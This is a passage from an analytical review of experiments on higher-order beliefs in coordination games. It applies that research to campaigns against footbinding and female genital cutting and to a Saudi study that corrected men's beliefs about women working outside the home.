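*The importance of higher-order beliefs to successful coordination* (Bosworth, 2017) gets closer to causes by changing what players know about their partners' expectations. The experiment used a modified stag hunt where the risky action was to invest. Players were more willing to invest when they believed their partners thought them likely to do so. But players who knew that their partners thought them unlikely to invest behaved no differently from players who didn't know what their partners thought. Bosworth concludes that resolving uncertainty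 about beliefs can make coordination markedly more efficient.

This pattern could arise because people assume the worst when they know nothing, but a switching threshold can also produce it without that bias. Suppose a player invests only if her forecast is at least 0.65. Her forecast starts at 0.5, so she plays safe. She still plays safe if bad news lowers it to 0.2, but she invests if good news raises it to 0.8.

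On the disc, where the threshold is 1/3, a player who starts at 0.5 chooses the distinct sector, and only bad news could change her choice. At Warwick, 80 per cent of recognisers chose the distinct sector with a partner without being told anything about his beliefs, so most of them seem to have started above the threshold.

Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, found the opposite pattern to Bosworth's. Their 104 students in Stockholm could each earn a sure 100 kronor by playing safe or 150 by taking a risk together. Anyone who took the risk alone earned nothing, so the threshold was 2/3. After one game without labels, they labelled each player "high trust" or "low trust" and told everyone that the labels were arbitrary.

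| What the players knew | Share who took the risk |
|---|---|
| No labels | 56% |
| Both knew her label was "high trust"; she did not know his | 59% |
| Both knew her label was "low trust"; she did not know his | 25% |
| Both knew his label was "high trust"; he did not know hers | 67% |
| Both knew his label was "low trust"; he did not know hers | 27% |

An arbitrary label contains no information about how trusting anyone is. It may have made the player who received it feel more or less trusting, but a comparison within the experiment suggests that this had only a small effect on her choices. When only she knew her label, being labelled "high trust" raised risk-taking by 4 percentage points if her partner's label was low and by 12 points if it was high. When her partner also knew her label, being labelled "high trust" raised risk-taking by 34 points.

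This is strong evidence that people respond to what a partner knows about them, but weaker evidence that they work out what that partner will believe as a result. Both players knew the label, and both knew that the other knew it, so they could simply have treated "high trust" as a shared cue to take the risk and "low trust" as a cue to play safe. Players in Fehr and colleagues' study used random public signals in much the same way.

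In Stockholm, the bad label discouraged players and the good label had little effect, whereas Bosworth's players responded to good news but not to bad. Different starting points could explain some of this difference, but 44 per cent of the Stockholm players had played safe without labels, and a "high trust" label persuaded few of them to switch. The Stockholm players always played the game without labels first, so the order of the games may account for part of the change from 56 per cent. The order of the labels was random, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

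In an earlier experiment with 234 students, Jansson and Eriksson based the labels on a questionnaire about trust. When partners knew a player's label, 52 per cent of high trusters took the risk, compared with 31 per cent of low trusters. In the other conditions, the figures were 49 and 43 per cent. A player's level of trust made little difference to their choice unless their partner knew the label.

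### Inferring beliefs from choices

Telling a player what her partner believes may make her consider something she would not have thought of herself. *Higher-order Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2021; journal version 2025) avoids this by inferring beliefs from choices. Four players move in turn, and each sees the earlier moves. A player can take a safe action worth 24 points or link to another player. A link pays 30 if the other player takes the safe action and 10 if he doesn't, so it is worth making only if he is at least 70 per cent likely to take the safe action.

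If everyone cares only about money and expects the same of the others, the first three players link to the last one. He then plays safe, because 24 is better than the 10 he would get by linking to any of them. They earn 30 each. The first player may have two kinds of doubt about this plan:

- She may suspect that the last player would rather take 10, and bring everyone else down to 10, than earn less than they do. This is a first-order doubt about his preferences.
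- She may trust the last player but suspect that one of the middle players doesn't. That player would play safe, the last player would link to her, and the first player would get only 10. This is a higher-order doubt.

Calford and Chakraborty changed the rules to separate these doubts. In one version, once the first player links to someone, the computer makes the other two link to the same person. The middle players' beliefs no longer matter, so a first player who still plays safe probably distrusts the person she would have linked to. In another version, a player must play safe if all three others link to him, which removes doubts about his preferences. In a third, the first player's choice determines everything, so only someone who wants to help the others should play safe.

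In the experiment, 144 students at the Australian National University each played two of the four versions. Calford and Chakraborty estimated the share who behaved in each of the following ways as first player, allowing for mistakes in about 9 per cent of choices.

| Type of first player | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Trusts the last player and expects the middle players to trust him | 7% |
| Trusts the last player but is unsure about the middle players | 45% |
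| Trusts the last player but expects a middle player not to | 20% |
| Distrusts the last player | 13% |
| Does not reason through the whole sequence | 10% |
| Prefers to play safe for the others' benefit | 5% |

About 65 per cent trusted the last player to act selfishly but were not confident that others did. Their trust was justified, since players in that position acted selfishly about 97 per cent of the time. Calford and Chakraborty conclude that most people's first-order and higher-order beliefs are inconsistent, and in their 2023 revision they put the share with consistent beliefs below 10 per cent.

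But the first players' doubts about the middle players were largely justified. The design implies that the analysed data include 336 plays of the original game. The first player linked to the last in 16 per cent of these, or about 54, and both middle players did the same in only 13.

Playing safe would have made sense even if people had estimated each other's types correctly. By the researchers' figures, 18 per cent of players either distrust the last player or like to play safe for others' benefit. If all the rest had linked to the last player, both middle players would have done so about 67 per cent of the time. Allowing for the few selfless or spiteful last players, the plan would have worked about 65 per cent of the time, less than the 70 per cent needed to justify it. A first player could therefore play safe because of small, accurate doubts about several people, much as members of a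 large group do in the weak-link game.

Only two people play on the disc, so small doubts don't accumulate in this way. The higher-order doubts also differ, because a recogniser on the disc wonders what her partner thinks of her, and her own choice depends on the answer. In Calford and Chakraborty's game, the first player wonders what others think of a third person, and the chain of beliefs ends with that person's preferences.

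### How far people trust each other's reasoning

A recogniser who worries about her partner's beliefs must assume that he will act on them. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured how many people make such assumptions, using games in which the players form a ring and each player's earnings depend on her own action and the next player's. One player has an action that is best whatever the others do. The player whose earnings depend on hers can work out his best reply if he expects her to take that action. The player whose earnings depend on his must expect him to reason this way, and so on.

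In Kneeland's experiment, 93 per cent of subjects were rational, meaning that they chose a best reply to their beliefs. Of all subjects, 71 per cent were also confident that others were rational, 44 per cent were also confident that others had this confidence, and 22 per cent went at least one level further.

If the same proportions applied to the disc, 93 per cent of recognisers could act on a doubt about whether the other player had seen the distinct sector. About 71 per cent could act on a doubt about whether the other player thought they had seen it, and 44 per cent on a doubt one level higher. These are upper limits, since a person who can act on a doubt may never have it. The rings also require people to work through a table of payoffs, which is harder in some ways than thinking about what a partner has noticed. Still, judging by these figures, most people can probably reason deeply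 enough for the higher-order failure described by Külpmann and Khantadze to occur, while doubts several levels up would affect few.

Alaoui and colleagues tested whether people adjust to a partner's ability to reason. They gave students a test of strategic sophistication, labelled them by their scores, and had the highest and lowest scorers play against both kinds of opponent. In the main game, the two players wanted to match each other's choice but preferred different matches. Each match paid 50 to one player and either 51 or 70 to the other, depending on the session.

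High scorers chose the other player's favourite option more often against low scorers than against each other, especially when the better payoff was 70. Low scorers played much the same against everyone. As a result, pairs with different labels matched more often than pairs with the same label, usually on the low scorer's favourite. The researchers attribute this to high scorers expecting a low scorer to stop thinking early, at his own favourite option, and adapting to that.

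This resembles the disc, where recognisers have to adapt to non-recognisers who are unaware of them. But the mechanism depends on players changing their minds as they keep thinking, because no option settles what they should choose. For two recognisers, the distinct sector does settle it, and neither gives anything up by choosing it. Alaoui and colleagues therefore show that people act on beliefs about how well others reason, but not that such beliefs stop recognisers from coordinating.

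### Optimism when information is precise

The theory of global games predicts that slight differences in private information can spread doubt until everyone plays safe. *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, by Szkup and Trevino, tests this prediction. In their game, the safe action pays nothing. The risky action costs *T* and, if it succeeds, returns *θ*, which varies from round to round. For middling values of *θ*, it succeeds only if both players choose it. Each player receives a private signal of *θ* whose error has a standard deviation of 0, 1, 10 or 20.

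In theory, as signals become very precise, players should take the risk only when *θ* is above about 2*T*, where taking it becomes risk-dominant. Most of Szkup and Trevino's subjects did use a cutoff, but with precise signals their cutoffs moved towards the efficient one, so they took the risk in many cases where, in theory, doubt should have stopped them.

To find out why, Szkup and Trevino asked some players for their beliefs. On average, players judged *θ* accurately, especially when their signals were fairly precise, but they were less accurate in forecasting the other player's action. They overestimated the other player's willingness to take the risk when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy. They seem to have treated uncertainty about *θ* as uncertainty about what the other player would do.

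This weakens the global-games case for black on the disc. If people with precise information trust each other more than they should, doubt may never start to spread among recognisers. However, recognisers on the disc get no precise information about how many others have seen the distinct sector. Their impressions are probably vague, and vague information made Szkup and Trevino's subjects pessimistic.

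### What questions can tell us about recognition

On the disc, a forecast depends on both *r*, the chance that the partner has recognised the distinct sector, and *a*, the chance that he will then choose it. In a stag hunt, the experimenter shows everyone both actions, so *r* is close to 1 and the forecast measures *a* alone. The stag hunt experiments therefore provide evidence of how willing people think others are to take a risk, but not of whether people suspect others of missing something.

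An experimenter could ask about *r* separately, as Külpmann and Khantadze's prediction task does indirectly. But such questions may lead players to notice the distinct sector, just as playing alone at the Technion may.

Asking about a partner's beliefs may also create the belief the question is meant to measure. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) asked players about their preferences, their forecasts and their guesses about the other player's forecast, and ran further sessions without the questions. The questions significantly changed choices in only one of eight games, but that one was a coordination game in which each player preferred a different match. Neumann and colleagues varied the order of their tasks and compared how strongly forecasts were related to choices. Only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, which could easily be due to chance.

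These checks are more reassuring about choices than about beliefs. If asking a player about her belief doesn't change her choice, she may have held the belief all along, or she may have made it up when asked and ignored it when choosing. Asking after the choice can't influence it, but she may then give whatever answer makes her choice look sensible.

People also don't always act on the beliefs they report. In Healy's coordination game, players often aimed for the match they preferred, although they were nearly certain that their partner would aim for the other one. When the second player could see the first player's choice, she almost always followed it. So a recogniser may pick black despite an optimistic forecast, or for some reason other than the pessimistic forecast she reports.

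Beliefs about other people's beliefs are hard to record as well as to interpret. A complete answer would give a probability for every forecast the partner might have. Healy asks only for the most likely forecast and how likely it is. This would miss a player who recognises the best action but is unsure whether the partner is confident or doubtful. *Higher-order learning* describes an experiment in which one player reports beliefs about a second player's beliefs, and a third reports beliefs about the first player's beliefs. These beliefs remained inaccurate even after players had received many pieces of information, partly because players misjudged how others learn.

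An experimenter could adapt Bosworth's approach to the disc without asking anyone about beliefs. The experimenter would pair people who had each chosen the distinct sector twice when playing alone, and truthfully tell each of them that their partner had done so too. One group would also learn that their partners knew this about them, a second group would learn that their partners didn't, and a third would learn nothing more. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a higher-order doubt can stop recognisers who have no first-order doubt from choosing the distinct sector. If the third group chose it as often as the first, recognisers would seem not to have such doubts unless someone suggests them.

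## Evidence from campaigns against harmful customs

Campaigners against a harmful custom can inform people privately or in front of each other. Külpmann and Khantadze think this choice helps explain why footbinding in China ended quickly while female genital cutting has declined slowly. In their view, cutting persists partly because most campaigns changed what families thought of the custom but not what they thought other families believed.

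### How footbinding ended

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet from the age of six to eight, bending the toes under and wrapping each foot tightly to keep it about four inches long. Footbinding was extremely painful and left women largely housebound. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains why even parents who opposed the custom followed it. Families expected their sons' brides to have bound feet, so parents who stopped on their own risked leaving a daughter unmarried. If enough families stopped together, their children could marry each other.

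Imperial edicts against footbinding in 1665 and 1847 failed. In 1874, missionaries founded the first society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one eventually had 300,000 members. These societies also told people that the rest of the world didn't bind women's feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since binding did lasting damage.

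Mackie's model has two critical numbers. The first, *k*, is the number of families that would be better off if they all stopped footbinding together, even though they would have fewer marriage partners to choose from. The second, *t*, is the tipping point beyond which every other family would also do better to stop. A pledge society can start with *k* families. Its members then gain from recruiting others and from persuading everyone that natural feet are better, which lowers *t*. Once *t* falls below the number of families that have pledged, the rest follow.

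### From pledges to beliefs about beliefs

In Külpmann and Khantadze's model, education changes a family's type to recogniser if the family learns about the harm and sees the alternative. The family may still continue the custom because it thinks other families haven't learned this, which is a first-order failure. Or it may think the others have learned it but will continue because they don't know that this family has too, which is a higher-order failure. Private education may leave both doubts in place, but a public declaration can remove them.

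Külpmann and Khantadze support this by contrasting footbinding with female genital cutting, which campaigners fought mainly through laws and education. Over 40 years, the share of women affected in certain countries fell only from about 51 to 37 per cent. They also cite the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argues that education works better when it is common knowledge. Another of their examples is Tostan, an organisation that combined education with public declarations and greatly reduced cutting in parts of Senegal. Mackie later learned that several Senegalese villages, including Malicounda, had devised the pledge without knowing of his theory.

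The comparison with China is weak. Tinghsien is a single rural area, while the figures for cutting cover whole countries. In national figures, sudden changes in different places at different times would look like a gradual decline. Külpmann and Khantadze also write that footbinding ended without a policy change, but Mackie reports that the new government banned it in 1912 and that the ban worked in many places.

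Mackie also discusses an objection from the anthropologist Hill Gates, who thinks footbinding declined because factory goods displaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Her survey respondents almost never recalled any direct campaigning against the custom. Mackie replies that anti-footbinding societies may have influenced rural families indirectly. If Gates is right, many families stopped because binding no longer had an economic benefit, whatever they believed about each other.

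Even if the pledges did end footbinding, they may not have done so by removing doubts about what others had recognised. Each family could have expected the others to go on binding even if it was common knowledge that every family preferred natural feet, just as players in the *l*/*h* game can get stuck on *l*. Mackie compares this with Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Drivers needed an agreed date because they could not have switched one at a time, even if every Swede had been convinced that the right was better.

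Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students as evidence that people were trapped in a bad convention. Of the women, 60 per cent thought that genital cutting should end, but 66 per cent planned it for their daughters, so at least 26 per cent planned it despite thinking it should end. The survey does not show why. These women may have doubted that other families agreed with them, doubted that others knew their views, or simply expected the custom to continue.

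Some people may not recognise the better alternative. In infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, the wound heals to leave only a small opening. Sudanese women told an interviewer that their urination was normal, and when she asked how long it took, they answered "Normal-about 15 minutes." Mackie thinks that isolated groups can forget that a better option exists. A campaigner who describes how other people live may therefore succeed by helping people recognise that option, without changing anyone's beliefs about what others believe.

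### Do families coordinate on cutting?

All these explanations except Gates's assume that families want to match each other. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this assumption in Sudan in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (*Science*, 2015). In their model, a marriage is worth *b* to each family but succeeds only if both families follow the same custom, and cutting reduces a family's payoff by *c*. If a share *s* of other families don't cut, a family's payoff is *sb* if it doesn't cut and (1 − *s*)*b* − *c* if it does. Not cutting is better when *s* is above (*b* − *c*)/2*b*. If *b* is three times *c*, this threshold is 1/3, the same as on the disc.

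Cutting should spread in communities below the threshold and decline in those above it, so rates should end up near zero or 100 per cent. To check this without relying on parents' answers, the researchers studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the state of Gezira. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she undergoes cutting, and traces remain on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical examination.

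One community had a rate of 100 per cent, and all the others had intermediate rates. When the communities are ranked from lowest to highest, the rates rise gradually, without the jump that the model predicts. A statistical model in which every community differs fitted the data far better than one with only two types.

An intermediate rate of cutting could still arise if a community contained two groups, one that married only cut women and one that married only uncut women. The researchers therefore measured 2,260 adults' automatic associations with cut and uncut girls. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one. The researchers also asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices. In every community, some said yes and others no.

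These results are strong evidence against a model in which every family has the same threshold, but families may still influence each other. Novak's *Persistent norms and tipping points* uses data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso to test a theory in which households differ in how many others must stop before they will. Suppose 30 per cent of families never cut, 40 per cent always do, and the other 30 per cent would stop if at least half of all families did not cut. The cutting rate can then stay at 70 per cent because of a coordination failure in the last group. If those families all stopped, 60 per cent of families would not be cutting, which is more than they require.

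In this example, a public declaration helps only if it persuades the undecided families that enough others will stop. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich news report that declarations may simply bring together families who were already inclined not to cut. Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the Sudanese study did not test any interventions, so it can't show whether this happens.

Families may also disagree about whether ending the custom would be better. In Külpmann and Khantadze's game, everyone who recognises the better action prefers to coordinate on it, but a parent who knows the health risks may still favour cutting for religious reasons. Kudo suspects that cutting declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences changed. There may also be more than two options. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* that a milder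 form of cutting has almost completely replaced the most severe one in Somalia. Families there may have coordinated on a compromise.

In *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about their preferences and expectations. Only 6.3 per cent of 5,163 adults wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and 0.5 per cent thought others in their area would approve of it. Most people thought nobody in their area wanted it. So there is little sign that families there continue cutting because they overestimate how many others support it.

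However, cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, so people may have hidden their support for it. A 2016 study of the same population used indirect questions and put support at 22 per cent. Uncut women in the area can now marry, so these answers also can't show what kept the custom going when uncut women couldn't marry.

### A private correction that changed behaviour

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) describe an experiment in Saudi Arabia in which they privately corrected men's beliefs about each other's views. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of about 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey on their phones, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that only 63 per cent of the others agreed.

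Half the men then saw the true figure for their session on their own screens. Next, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The researchers phoned the men three to five months later.

| Outcome | Men not shown the figure | Men shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
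| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support, months later | 44% | 57% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in employment. Showing men the figure raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent among those who had not overestimated the others' support, but made no significant difference among those who had.

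A man who supports women working outside the home is in a similar position to a recogniser, and his belief about how many other men agree is like a first-order belief about recognition. The researchers corrected this belief without telling his neighbours. This seems to have changed some men's decisions, which suggests that information about other people's views can have an effect without being public. However, men who saw the figure may have assumed that everyone else in the room had seen it too, as students in the Rome advice experiment seem to have done.

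The researchers also gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Only 18 per cent of those given no information about men's views chose the mall job, compared with 33 per cent of those who learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

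These experiments are about fear of disapproval more than coordination. A woman can take a job whether or not her neighbours do, so her husband may only need to know that they won't think badly of him. By contrast, parents deciding whether to have a daughter cut may need to know whether other families will let their sons marry uncut women.

Higher-order beliefs can matter even when the obstacle is disapproval. A neighbour who privately approves of working wives may still criticise a wife who works if he thinks everyone else disapproves. The clearest effects in the follow-up were on applications and interviews, which neighbours can't easily see. The experiment was too small to establish an effect on employment, the step most exposed to their judgement.

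Attempts to correct beliefs privately can also fail to change those beliefs. Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025), in *Does it matter what others think?*, studied more than 3,000 parents in five Ethiopian regions. Many who said that cutting should stop still planned it for a daughter, and parents overestimated local support for it. The researchers told randomly chosen parents about opposition to cutting in a nearby community, but this had no detectable effect even on their reported beliefs. The experiment therefore can't show whether parents would act differently if their beliefs did change.

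### What a public pledge changes

None of these cases shows that higher-order doubt kept a custom going. Külpmann and Khantadze accept that telling families that others have also received the education might be enough, which would be much cheaper than creating common knowledge. They also warn against generalising from students at a European university to small rural communities. Their claim that ignoring higher-order beliefs can have severe consequences is too strong for an experiment in which so few of the participants who recognised the best action showed the higher-order pattern.

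A successful pledge is poor evidence of higher-order doubt because it changes several things at once:

- It shows each family how many others want to stop, which corrects first-order beliefs.
- It shows them that the others have seen this too, which changes higher-order beliefs.
- It commits the families who sign, since breaking a public promise damages a family's honour.
- It makes stopping less costly, because the families who sign also promise that their sons will marry women who have not undergone the custom.

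A pledge could therefore work even if no family had wondered what others thought of its beliefs. It could also mislead people if families signed without meaning it. *False Commitments* describes a randomised experiment in a 2008 survey that tested whether people misstate their views on genital cutting and early marriage.

To isolate the effect of higher-order beliefs, campaigners could tell every family in a group of villages how many of their neighbours want to give up the custom, using the same accurate figure throughout. In half the villages, chosen at random, they would also tell families that everyone had received this figure. Nobody would promise anything. If more families gave up the custom in those villages, beliefs about others' beliefs would be the most likely explanation, provided that families in the other villages hadn't already assumed that everyone had the figure.

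Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*. They tested, with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan, whether information about public support for women's political activism has a different effect when women know that others have the same information.

Two registered trials on genital cutting mainly target first-order beliefs. *Correcting Misperceptions About FGM*, planned for Bamako, Mali, between July and October 2026, tests whether correcting women's beliefs about support for cutting changes their attitudes and intentions. In Egypt, *Trading Rights for Rings* is designed to tell married people who have no children, or only very young ones, what young unmarried men think about marriage and cutting. The beliefs it targets are about the men's own views, although its full title calls them "second-order beliefs". A test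 of higher-order doubt would also have to change what parents think those men believe about the parents.
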